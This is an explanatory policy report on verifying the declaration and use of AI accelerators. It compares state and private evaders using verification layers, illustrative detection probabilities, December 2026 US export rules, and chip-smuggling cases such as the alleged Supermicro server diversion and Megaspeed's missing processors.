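# State and Private Evaders in the Design of Compute Verification

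## What does compute verification check, and when does a layer bind?

Compute verification means checking that the owners of large collections of AI chips have declared them and use them as the rules allow. These chips, called accelerators, are data-center processors built for training and running AI models. The verifier can be a state, an agency or a third party. Most of the methods exist only as proposals, and researchers designed many of them for treaties between rival powers. The rules that governments enforce today are mostly export controls, which apply mainly to companies.

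The verifier faces two kinds of evader. A private evader is a firm, broker or criminal group that breaks the rules without control of a state's powers, and it has to buy, divert or rent its chips. A state evader is a government that breaks the rules itself, using its industry, law and intelligence services. Some governments can also make their own chips. A method that works well against smugglers may do little against a government.

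### Why verifiers count chips

Training a large AI model takes more arithmetic than a handful of chips could do in any useful time, so developers split the work among thousands of accelerators and run them together for months. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), defines a large AI project as one that uses thousands of high-end chips over multiple months. It adds that frontier projects were already nearing hundreds of thousands of chips in early 2025. In an illustrative case, with illustrative figures throughout, an evader wants to run 30,000 accelerators of the class of Nvidia's H100, a widely used data-center chip, outside verification. That would be a serious project, though well short of the largest. Over 100 days, those chips would supply 3 million chip-days of work, which would take a single chip about 8,200 years. Since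 chips differ in power, and an evader with newer chips needs fewer of them, analysts often state quantities in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would supply the same computing power.

A verifier could in principle track something other than chips, such as electricity, data or algorithms. But electricity has many other uses, as Baker and colleagues point out, and data and algorithms take up very little physical space. An algorithm can be emailed across a border, whereas 30,000 accelerators have to be physically shipped. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, add that the AI chip supply chain is narrow and suited to monitoring. They prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centers, partly because a covert site may be hard to find and partly because distributed training lets several sites work as one. They give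 5,000 chips as an example of a group that could join such a run; the illustrative 30,000 would fill six sites of that size.

Counting chips becomes less effective over time because factories make more accelerators each year, each accelerator does more work, and better algorithms get more out of the same work. Baker and colleagues conclude that no verification system is likely to keep a fixed level of AI capability out of reach indefinitely. Such a system could monitor the newest capabilities while others prepare defenses. Small projects fall outside the scheme, and Baker and colleagues concede that a frontier model may not need large-scale deployment to be dangerous.

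### What the verifier has to establish

Baker and colleagues started from a framework that the International Atomic Energy Agency uses for nuclear material. Organizations first declare which large clusters of accelerators they own and what they run on them. The verifier then has four subgoals.

- Declared uses are reported accurately. If a developer says that a cluster trained a certain model on certain data, it really did.
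- Declared uses follow the rules. An honest declaration can still describe a violation, for instance a deployment that lacked a required approval, which the developer hopes nobody will notice.
- Declared clusters have no hidden uses. The computing time of the known chips has to add up, with no remainder large enough for a secret project.
- No undeclared clusters exist, whether at a separate site, inside a known data center or scattered over many locations under one owner.

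If all four claims are true, nobody has broken the rules with large-scale computing. In practice, the verifier will have some confidence in each claim, but not certainty. An evader who wants 30,000 accelerators outside verification (again, an illustrative number) has to defeat the check for hidden uses or the check for undeclared clusters, because the checks on accuracy and rule-following cover only reported work.

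To meet the subgoals, Baker and colleagues propose six layers:

1. On-chip security features make accelerators log traces of their own activity, which the verifier can analyze without seeing the owner's secrets.
2. Off-chip network taps, vetted by both sides, intercept the data that chips exchange and look for discrepancies with the declared use.
3. Off-chip analog sensors, such as power meters, show roughly how much computing a site has done, while separate trusted chips test whether the declared work accounts for it.
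4. Whistleblower programs give staff a channel and a reason to report violations.
5. Interviews with personnel may bring out inconsistencies in a false account.
6. National intelligence agencies collect human, cyber and signals intelligence on their own initiative.

Baker and colleagues define a layer as a set of similar mechanisms that covers all four subgoals, so that a full version of any one layer could verify compliance alone. They say the on-chip and off-chip hardware layers will probably remain open to circumvention until research makes substantial progress. The personnel-based layers need much less preparation, but how well they work is unclear. Satellite images and open-source information are less robust supplements and are not among the six layers.

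For evaders who want to hide chips, it is more useful to sort the methods into four groups by the kind of evidence they rest on, and to call each group a layer in that looser sense. Chip accounting tracks chips from factory to disposal through sales records, registries and inspections. On-chip mechanisms are functions built into a chip that report or limit where or how it is used. Facility detection finds data centers from outside, using imagery, heat, power use, construction or public records. Personnel-based verification gets information from people through whistleblowing, interviews or intelligence work. Network taps and analog sensors attach to clusters the verifier already knows about, so they can help when an evader misuses a declared site but can't help find an undeclared one.

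### When a layer binds

Baker and colleagues reason that a party trying to avoid detection will go for whichever subgoal carries the lowest chance of being caught, so the whole system's chance of catching it is roughly that lowest chance. The same reasoning applies to routes, the different ways of getting unwatched computing power.

Suppose several layers watch one route, and each has a probability p of catching the evader before the project is finished. If the layers work independently, the evader gets through only when every one of them misses. The chance of being caught on that route is then

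1 − Π(1 − p)

where Π means multiplying the terms for all the layers together. The evader takes the available route with the lowest result. The binding layer is the one whose removal would most lower the chance of catching an evader who does this.

In an illustrative case, the verifier catches diversion, the rerouting of chips to a forbidden buyer, with probability 0.8, and misuse of a declared site with probability 0.7. A firm with only these two routes chooses misuse and runs a 0.7 risk of being caught. A state can also put chips it makes itself in a hidden site. The verifier finds that site through imagery with probability 0.3 and through human sources with probability 0.4, for a combined risk of 1 − (0.7 × 0.6) = 0.58. This is lower than the risk of either other route, so the state builds the hidden site. Its risk would fall to 0.4 without imagery and to 0.3 without human sources, so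 human sources are the layer that binds.

This comparison holds the figures for diversion and misuse fixed, which is valid only if neither depends on a single layer. If chip accounting supplied the whole 0.8 for diversion, removing it would leave diversion with no risk, and even a state with its own factories would go back to buying chips. Chip accounting would then bind against the state as well, although the state never uses that route while accounting is in place. Human sources keep their position if more than one layer contributes to the 0.8, such as chip accounting at 0.6 and on-chip mechanisms at 0.5. The table shows the state's position on that assumption, with the figure for misuse held at 0.7 throughout. All the numbers are illustrative.

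| Layer removed | Diversion | Misuse of a declared site | Own chips at a hidden site | State's safest route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Human sources | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Imagery | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Chip accounting | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| On-chip mechanisms | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.58 |

The weakest assumption here is that the layers are independent. They can fail for the same reason, because a government careful enough to keep a site out of satellite pictures will probably also be careful about whom it employs there. With imagery at 0.3 and human sources at 0.4, the true combined figure could be anywhere from 0.4, if imagery reveals only sites that human sources would have revealed anyway, to 0.7, if the two never find the same site. The figure of 0.58 is correct only if the two are independent. The ranking doesn't change,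 since removing human sources leaves 0.3 however much the two overlap.

One layer can also make another more effective. An informant's tip tells analysts where to point a satellite, and if some of imagery's 0.3 comes from such tips, losing the informants would weaken verification more than the table shows. The inputs are also not estimates. Baker and colleagues call the effectiveness of every personnel-based layer unclear, so the 0.4 for human sources is a placeholder.

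Baker and colleagues acknowledge two further limits. An evader may choose a riskier route because the safest one, such as a hidden site full of home-made chips, costs too much. It may also split a violation across several routes. In the illustrative case, a firm could get half its chips by diversion and half by misuse. If both halves are equally hard to catch, splitting is less risky than misuse alone, which carries a 0.7 risk, only when the chance of catching each half is below about 0.45. That is possible because methods based on sampling and approximation are poor at distinguishing small violations from noise.

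### The rules in December 2026

American export controls are the existing rules closest to compute verification. According to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026), exporters already needed a license before November to ship advanced chips to about 40 countries, and to supply companies headquartered in China and other restricted countries, wherever those companies operate. In January the US export-control agency loosened the policy for China itself by moving certain chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). The conditions printed in the Federal Register cap shipments of a product to China and Macau at 50% of the volume shipped for use in the United States, and require the recipient to screen its remote users. Nvidia has since stopped selling the licensed H200,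 the most advanced chip it could ship to China, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

Until November, the controls did not stop Chinese companies from renting the same chips in data centers abroad, as A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains. On November 16 the Bureau of Industry and Security released a rule to restrict this, due to take effect on publication three days later. The rule requires suppliers to get a license if they know that a data center anywhere will give companies from restricted countries access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the export rules' measure of raw computing speed. That is about 750 H100s, according to a TechCrunch estimate cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The illustrative order of 30,000 would be about forty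 times the limit. Linked data centers count as one, so splitting the order among them would not avoid the license requirement, and chips already installed abroad can come under the rule if their use changes, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Operators that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a license.

The November rule also imposes reporting duties. Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a license. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that recipients headquartered in the United States are exempt but must report monthly. If a data center refuses to give information about its customers, the rule presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use. Separately, Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centers there will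 have to disclose their chip imports and power use, The Vanguard USA reports.

These rules cover part of one of the four subgoals, the search for undeclared clusters. They focus on who holds and rents the chips, and they rely heavily on what companies tell their suppliers. They do not provide a general way to check what a declared cluster has trained.

Three American bills would go further. The Chip Security Act targets smuggling, the AI Overwatch Act would give Congress more say over exports of advanced chips, and the Match Act would press allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Eastland reports that by early December congressional leaders had cleared all three for inclusion in the final annual defense bill. They are not yet law, although Congress has passed that bill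 every year for half a century.

The Chip Security Act comes closest to actual verification. The version that a House committee passed in March would require, within a year of enactment, that exported chips have a mechanism for detecting diversion. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a self-described non-lawyer, quotes the text and finds a weakness in it. The bill accepts either location checks or audits at the buyer's site, and the audits need only be "periodic", so an owner who knows the date can move chips before the auditors arrive.

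Everything beyond this is still a proposal, and researchers differ somewhat on how soon it could work. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, think that states could verify compliance with rules on data-center AI within a few years if they made a serious effort, which would include installing special-purpose hardware and building a data center that both sides trust. Scher and Thiergart write that the vast majority of the approaches they reviewed need years of research first, but that inspectors could start visiting data centers, counting chips and setting up cameras immediately if they were given access.

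Access depends on diplomacy, and the United States and China have made only a small start on it. In September they agreed on a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI. The dialogue's stated purpose was to exchange views on risks and benefits, and the two governments also promised a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to official statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026).

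In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the work had begun "by establishing a new dialogue with China", according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that he expected the two sides to continue it in Shenzhen and to share practices for testing advanced models. Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, three days after Washington issued the remote-access rule, which two Chinese ministries publicly opposed. Xi called for closer communication on AI safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent later said the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement contains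 this. Neither government appears to have published an account of a formal session of the dialogue.

The announced topics do not include declaring accelerators or inspecting data centers. Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected at most a mechanism for incident notification. According to Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, even that would first require each government to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two governments would then have to agree on which ones to pass on.

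## What can a state do that a firm or criminal group cannot?

A state's biggest advantage over a firm is legal. If a firm hides accelerators, the government of the country where it hides them can send in the police, whereas a state that hides accelerators on its own territory commands the police. States also tend to be better at obtaining accelerators, attacking hardware, concealing their activity and controlling staff, and they tend to be more patient. But these advantages are mostly matters of degree, and some states lack several of them.

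Scher and Thiergart assume that well-resourced governments will try to subvert verification, and leave less capable adversaries to future work. Baker and colleagues count a method as internationally effective only if it works against states determined to hide violations. A method that meets this standard should also work against a firm, but it may be needlessly expensive for that purpose, because firms have weaknesses that states don't.

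### Chips, sites, staff and time

When a private evader gets chips, a seller, shipper or landlord always knows something about the deal. The evader also needs a lot of money. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a proposal with a full draft treaty. At that price, the illustrative order of 30,000 would cost about $940 million. Few criminal groups could spend that much on one purchase, and a firm able to do so would have accountants and lenders who might ask about it.

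A state can also take over chips that companies on its territory already own. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites the research group Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of them to particular companies and attributed another 1.12 million to China without naming the owners. The illustrative 30,000 would be less than 3% of that 1.12 million.

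According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites can look for a hidden site without anyone's cooperation, but drones and aircraft need access to the airspace, and a check of electricity records needs the utility's help. If a firm is hiding the site, the host state can grant both over the firm's objections, but a state hiding its own site can close its airspace and tell the utility to keep its records private. It can also build on military land, where Scher and colleagues think rivals may be unable to gather intelligence. It can't do much about how much power the site draws, since 30,000 H100s (an illustrative number) draw roughly 30 megawatts whoever owns them. Even so, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

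Every evader risks being exposed by its own staff. A firm can fire or sue an employee who talks, and a criminal group can threaten one. A state can also imprison people for revealing secrets, monitor their phones and stop them from leaving the country. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) examines how AI companies could protect research secrets from thieves, which takes many of the same measures as keeping a secret from a verifier. The strictest measures include government-standard vetting, isolated facilities and limits on researchers' travel and communication. The paper concludes that companies might need a government's help with some of these.

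International law gives informants little protection against their own governments. Scher and colleagues point out that neither the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty nor its inspection system protects informants from state retaliation, so their draft adds whistleblower protections and asylum.

States can also wait longer. A company has to earn something from its chips before they become outdated, whereas a government can run a project for decades at a loss. Waiting can also reduce the number of chips an evader needs. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that, for language models from 2012 to 2023, the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. As an illustration, if that continued for two years, 3,750 accelerators could do what takes 30,000 today. Waiting is useful to a government that wants one capability and doesn't mind getting it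 late. A firm gains less from waiting because its competitors improve at the same rate.

But an evader that already holds hidden chips risks discovery for as long as it keeps them. If the chance of discovery is 10% a year and the years are independent, the chance over five years is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. These numbers are illustrative too, and a state that gets better at hiding its site with practice would face a lower risk in later years.

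### Who can search the evader

A private evader's host state can search the evader's buildings, seize its servers, demand its bank records and tap its phones. The state can also offer a lighter sentence to an accomplice who testifies. Regulators can audit a registered company without suspecting it of wrongdoing. A criminal group keeps no honest records to audit, so the police have to find it before they can use the same powers against it.

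Domestic policing adds to what a foreign verifier can do. Suppose, for illustration, that the police would catch a private evader with probability 0.5 and foreign intelligence services would do so with probability 0.3. If the two work independently, the combined chance is 1 − (0.5 × 0.7) = 0.65. When the host state is itself the evader, the police contribute nothing and the chance falls to 0.3. It may fall further, because the same police can now look for foreign agents and informants. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues relies on both intelligence agencies and domestic law enforcement to locate existing chips, and it would lose the help of domestic law enforcement against a state evader.

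Inspectors are left with the access that a state has agreed to in advance. The draft provides for challenge inspections, an idea taken from the Chemical Weapons Convention, in which one member can demand a visit to a suspicious site in another member's territory. When a member raises a concern, the accused state has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain. But while police can enforce a search warrant against a firm or criminal group, inspectors turned away by a state's soldiers can only report the refusal.

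A state's refusal to cooperate is still informative. Baker and colleagues suggest that a treaty could presume a violation when a party won't cooperate, as the nuclear regime does, and could also make the refusal itself a breach. The American export rule of November contains a similar presumption against data centers that won't give information about their customers. The consequences differ for firms and states, though. A supplier can stop shipping to a data center, and a prosecutor can take a company to court. For a state, the draft treaty lists measures such as sanctions and the surrender of hardware, with sabotage, seizure and military strikes as a last resort. Other governments have to decide whether the evidence justifies any of these measures, and they may want stronger evidence than a customs officer needs to hold a shipment.

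The countries also have to agree on who decides whether a violation has occurred. The draft gives that decision to an Executive Council whose first members are the United States and China. If either came under suspicion, it would have a seat on the body judging its case. The draft partly makes up for this by supporting each country's independent efforts to verify what the other does. Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis doesn't cover how the two countries would check each other's domestic enforcement. That is a large omission if the evader is a government, because a government controls its own domestic enforcement.

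This contrast has limits. A government with independent courts, an opposition and a free press can't count on every prosecutor or legislator to keep quiet. Outside investigators can search a firm only as far as its host state allows, and some hosts may prefer to shelter it. American officials can't enter a data center in Malaysia without Malaysia's consent, however strong their evidence against the tenant. A firm can also choose its host or spread its work across several countries, while a government has to keep its chips at home if it wants to control the police who could search them.

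### Which hardware attacks they can afford

In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) argues that whether an on-chip mechanism is "tamper-proof" depends on who is attacking it, and divides attackers into three tiers.

- **Commercial actors** want to avoid license costs or reporting duties. Their attacks are mostly on software, such as poorly protected firmware or flaws in the code that checks a license. Existing techniques can stop these in principle, for instance by making a chip run only code that its manufacturer has signed.
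- **Well-resourced non-state actors** operate in permissive jurisdictions. They can also attack some chips physically, using equipment that is commercially available. For both this tier and the first, Ansari's standard is that cheating should cost more than complying.
- **Nation-states** have specialized laboratories that can take a chip apart and alter its circuits. Ansari considers this too expensive to repeat on thousands of chips, and worries more about a state that plants a weakness during design or manufacture, which would then be in every chip of a production run. Against states the standard is that an attack should leave evidence for inspectors to find.

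The claim about expense is plausible, but Ansari gives no cost per chip. In the illustrative case, a state would have to repeat the work 30,000 times. Whether that is prohibitive depends on how long each chip takes and how much the state wants the result.

An attack during manufacture avoids the repetition, but it is far easier for a state with chip factories in its jurisdiction. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, a paper from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, examines threats from design through fabrication and finds that no single countermeasure gives enough protection.

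The 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at the research organization RAND, gives a finer scale to help AI companies protect their trained models from theft. The scale grades operations by "operational capacity", from OC1 to OC5. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues used the same five categories in 2026.

| Category | People | Time | Budget, up to | State resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
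| OC1, amateur | 1 | Days | $1,000 | None |
| OC2, opportunistic professional | 1 | Weeks | $10,000 | None |
| OC3, crime syndicate or insider | 10, or one insider | Months | $1 million | None |
| OC4, standard operation by a leading cyber institution | 100 | A year | $10 million | Legal cover, interception of communications |
| OC5, top-priority operation by a top institution | 1,000 | Years | $1 billion | The same, with access built up over decades |

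Ansari's boundary between non-state actors and nation-states roughly matches the step from OC3 to OC4, where state resources first appear. But RAND's levels classify operations rather than actors. The top cyber powers can run OC4 operations more than a hundred times a year, and they reserve OC5 for a handful of priorities. A verifier may therefore face a moderate threat or an extreme one from the same government, depending on how much that government cares about the project. A government would probably give a lot of attention to a secret cluster that costs $940 million, the illustrative price.

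States and criminals differ less in technique than one would expect from their budgets. RAND's experts assessed 38 methods of attack and judged only eight to be feasible for attackers in the top two categories, OC4 or OC5, but probably not for anyone below. They also agreed less about these two categories than about the others, which is unsurprising because few such operations become public. A state that has developed an attack can reuse it at little extra cost.

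RAND's scale doesn't transfer neatly to verification because, apart from insiders, attackers in its first three categories start with no access to what they are trying to steal. A firm that wants to defeat a function on its own chips has full access to them and can take its time. *Secure, Governable Chips*, a 2024 report from the Washington think tank CNAS, warned that commercial versions of these security technologies typically aren't designed to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware. Private evaders are therefore more dangerous to on-chip mechanisms than their place on RAND's scale suggests.

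The scale also combines money and state power, a simplification RAND acknowledges. The illustrative purchase would use nearly the whole budget of an OC5 operation. A large company could afford it but would still have no legal cover.

### Evaders that don't fit the division

Most states can't make advanced chips. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, that three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and that only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Even the chip-making states depend on one another for frontier chips, though a state may accept weaker chips if it can make them at home.

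A chip-importing state that wants, say, 30,000 accelerators has to order from the same few suppliers as a firm would, and its orders show up in the same sales records. Once the chips arrive, it can hide them as a great power could, because it controls its own police, airspace and military bases. It may also be good at attacking computer systems. RAND cites an estimate that North Korea, which has no advanced chip industry, spends 10 to 20% of its military budget on cyber operations, or about $400 million to $800 million. But a chip-importing state depends on its suppliers for its next order, so they could make inspections a condition of sale.

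The largest technology firms are hard to classify. They spend more in a year than most governments. Google and Amazon design their own accelerators, and chip designers routinely take faulty chips apart to find the fault, so placing these firms in Ansari's first tier, which consists mostly of software-based attacks, would underestimate them. But they need outside foundries to manufacture their designs, and the foundry knows how many chips it has delivered. They also answer to courts, so a prosecutor with a warrant can demand documents that a foreign intelligence service might spend years trying to get.

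CNAS instead sorted the problem by behavior, distinguishing minimally, covertly and openly adversarial settings. States and private evaders can each appear in more than one of these. A government that cheats on a treaty while remaining a member has to look compliant, so it can't let an inspector find a broken seal at a declared site. A criminal group that has already smuggled its chips out of the verifier's reach may not care about seals. In this respect the state is more constrained, at least until it decides to leave the treaty.

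So the verifier has to know who makes the evader's chips and who commands the police where the evader keeps them, as well as whether the evader is a state. The table compares four typical cases on the six points, though real evaders will often fall between these cases.

| | Criminal group | Large technology firm | Chip-importing state | Chip-making state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Source of chips** | Buys, diverts or rents them | Buys them, or designs its own for a foundry to make | Imports them, or takes over chips already in the country | Makes them, often with foreign equipment or parts |
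| **Hardware attacks** | Software attacks and some physical ones | Software attacks, plus laboratory work if it designs chips | Laboratory attacks on individual chips | Laboratory attacks, and changes during manufacture |
| **Concealment** | Depends on landlords and utilities | Can hide work inside large declared sites | Military land, closed airspace, control over utilities | The same as a chip-importing state |
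| **Control of staff** | Money and threats | Contracts, dismissal, lawsuits | Vetting, surveillance, prison | The same as a chip-importing state |
| **Patience** | Months, until the money runs out | A few years, under pressure from competitors | Years, if it can replace its chips | Decades |
| **Who can search it** | The host state's police, once they find it | The host state's police, regulators and courts | Foreign inspectors with its consent, which suppliers can press for | Foreign inspectors with its consent |

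## Do purchase records and inspections stop firms and smugglers?

Purchase records and inspections stop some smuggling and help prosecutors afterwards, but they have failed to stop the smuggling of large numbers of chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, 22 times the illustrative order of 30,000. In the largest alleged schemes, the paperwork looked right, and nobody reliably checked whether the chips were at the locations listed.

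### From sale to disposal

Chip accounting depends on a chain of custody, an unbroken record of who has held each chip and where. A complete system would follow each chip through seven steps.

1. Sale: the manufacturer records each chip's serial number and its buyer. So few companies make advanced accelerators that these records could be nearly complete.
2. Customer check: the seller finds out who owns the buyer, what the chips are for, and whether the buyer has the space and electricity to run them.
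3. Shipment: the exporter declares the contents and destination, and gets a license if the destination needs one.
4. Registration: the new owner enters the chips and their location in a registry that the verifier can read.
5. Inspection: someone visits the site and compares the chips there with the registry.
6. Resale: both parties report the transfer, and the new owner goes through the same check as the original buyer.
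7. Disposal: the owner proves that a discarded chip no longer works. Otherwise it could report the chip as scrapped and keep using it.

Export controls deal mainly with the steps up to shipment. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) proposed that the Bureau of Industry and Security require a notice whenever a controlled chip is exported, re-exported or transferred to a new owner. These notices would supply much of what a registry needs. Disposal will matter more as the chips from today's big purchases wear out.

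An accurate shipping record can be useless without the later steps. In a Los Angeles case, the shipments had papers for Malaysia or Singapore that appeared valid when the goods left the United States, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). Neither destination required a license at the time, so a customs officer could have read all the papers without finding a reason to hold the goods.

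### How many chips to check

Inspectors don't have to look at every chip. Suppose that a firm has registered 1,000,000 chips and has secretly sold 30,000 of them. (All numbers in this example are illustrative.) A chip picked at random from the registry has a 3% chance of being missing, so the chance that 100 random picks include at least one missing chip is

1 − 0.97^100 ≈ 95%

This works only if the inspectors can tell that a chip is missing. If the firm can deceive them about nine missing chips in ten, each check has a 0.3% chance of revealing a missing chip, and the chance that 100 checks reveal at least one falls to 1 − 0.997^100, or about 26%. The inspectors would have to check about 1,000 chips to get back to 95%.

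Even that assumes each fake succeeds or fails independently. Fakes of the same design will more likely all succeed or all fail. If there is a 90% chance that they always deceive inspectors and a 10% chance that they never do, 100 checks have only a 9.5% chance of finding the gap, and more checks cannot raise that chance above 10%.

| Chips checked (illustrative) | No deception | Each fake has a 90% chance of working | 90% chance that every fake works |
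|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95% | 26% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 95% | 10% |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 10% |

How reliably inspectors identify servers therefore matters more than how many they sample. An inspector who compares serial numbers on labels with a list checks only the labels, not the hardware. Inspectors do better to switch a server on and make it do some work, which takes longer but needs only a small sample.

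The sample size needed depends on the share of chips missing rather than the number. Epoch AI has counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. If the illustrative 30,000 were missing from that total, or about 0.15%, 2,000 random checks would have about a 95% chance of finding a gap. That is a manageable number of checks, but the verifier would need a complete list of chips, access to every site, and the right to choose which chips to check. Sampling also can't find chips that nobody registered.

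### The Supermicro case

Prosecutors allege this failure of identification in the largest American smuggling case. In March 2026 they charged three people connected with Supermicro, a California company that builds AI servers: a co-founder, a manager in its Taiwan office and an outside broker. The details come from the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*. They are allegations, although the broker has since pleaded guilty.

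Prosecutors say the defendants got a company in Southeast Asia to order about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 and pose as the servers' final user. The servers went to Southeast Asia through Taiwan, and many then continued to China in unmarked boxes. At least $510 million worth allegedly reached China between late April and mid-May 2025. Epoch AI converts the full $2.5 billion into about 141,000 H100-equivalents. At the same rate, $510 million would be about 29,000, so the scheme would have delivered nearly all of the illustrative order of 30,000 in about three weeks.

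A customer check might have caught this early. Prosecutors say in the indictment, quoted by Epoch AI, that the buyer could not store or use the quantities it was ordering. Anyone who compared the orders with the buyer's floor space and power supply should have become suspicious. But the defendants allegedly gave Supermicro false documents stating that the buyer would use the servers itself, and one of those accused of arranging the deception sat on Supermicro's board.

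In August 2025, Supermicro's compliance staff audited the buyer and recorded 2,107 servers, EconoTimes reports. Prosecutors allege that the auditors were shown non-working copies after the real servers had left for China. The sample was big enough, and an auditor who tried to run even one copy would have discovered the deception. According to KEYT, the indictment alleges that one auditor was off-site during the audit, enjoying entertainment that the buyer had paid for.

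Some of the same copies allegedly reappeared in December 2025, when the US Commerce Department came to inspect. The Justice Department describes this as an attempt to pass the inspection, which does not establish whether it succeeded.

The broker pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracy to obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. EconoTimes reports that he must testify if prosecutors ask him to. The co-founder has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027, while the Taiwan manager is still at large. Supermicro is not a defendant. The company said in a statement carried by Associated Press that the alleged conduct broke its policies and that it was cooperating with the investigation.

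### Megaspeed's missing chips

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, is under suspicion because it reportedly imported more Nvidia processors than Nvidia found at its sites. Epoch AI quotes press reports that the company had imported at least 136,000, while Nvidia's own survey found equipment equivalent to about 86,000. The other 50,000 could be in storage or in transit. Megaspeed has said there is no evidence of illicit transfers, and it has hired outside lawyers to investigate, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in 2025* (2026).

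If 50,000 of 136,000 listed chips are missing, ten random checks have about a 99% chance of detecting that some are gone. Proving where they went is much harder. In 2024, an American official visiting a Malaysian data center found Nvidia equipment still in its packaging, according to Expansión's *Crónica de una renuncia* (2026). This raised fears that the equipment would go on to China, but a company may have innocent reasons for leaving its servers packed.

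The investigation moved slowly. The Commerce Department opened it in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025, according to the US Department of Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026). In June 2025, American agents and Singaporean police inspected Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. Its statement of November 2026 announced no charges.

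In February 2025, Singapore began its own investigation into possible false declarations about server purchases. It found insufficient evidence that the former chief executive had committed a crime, the Los Angeles Times reports. The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026) reports that the police nevertheless warned her and barred her from returning, and that investigations continue.

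Indonesian police also searched a Megaspeed subsidiary at the FBI's request and found unused server racks but no processors. That account, in The Straits Times' *Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary* (2026), comes from one unnamed official.

Some American officials suspect Megaspeed's former chief executive of working for Chinese intelligence, so the case may not be purely private. The US attorney general said in November that the Justice Department had reached no conclusion, and Beijing rejects the claim. A smuggling ring with a government behind it still has to buy its chips from somebody, so the same records apply to it.

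### Smaller cases

By mid-November 2026, the US Department of Justice had counted 17 defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration. In the clearest conviction, a Houston-area man and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty to smuggling Nvidia H100s and H200s. Prosecutors called Hao Global a shell company with virtually no assets and traced more than $50 million of its funding to China, according to KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025).

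It isn't entirely clear how much of this shipment the authorities stopped. KEDT quotes the US attorney as saying they seized millions of dollars' worth of chips and kept about $100 million more from leaving. Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips* reports that about $50 million worth reached China, which is consistent with that. But it also says law enforcement stopped the $160 million worth he had tried to export. That was the total, so its two figures can't both be right.

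In March 2026 prosecutors charged three more people with conspiring to smuggle chips to China through Thailand, according to a Justice Department text in MCAC's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* (2026). Taiwanese prosecutors are also bringing cases. The table separates investigators' claims from admissions.

| Case | Claimed scale | Latest reported status | Source |
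|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro servers | $2.5 billion ordered, at least $510 million diverted | One guilty plea, one plea of not guilty, one fugitive | US Department of Justice, EconoTimes |
| Megaspeed | About 50,000 processors unaccounted for | Criminal investigation, no charges announced | Epoch AI, US Department of Justice |
| Hao Global | $160 million bought or sought | Owner and company pleaded guilty | KEDT |
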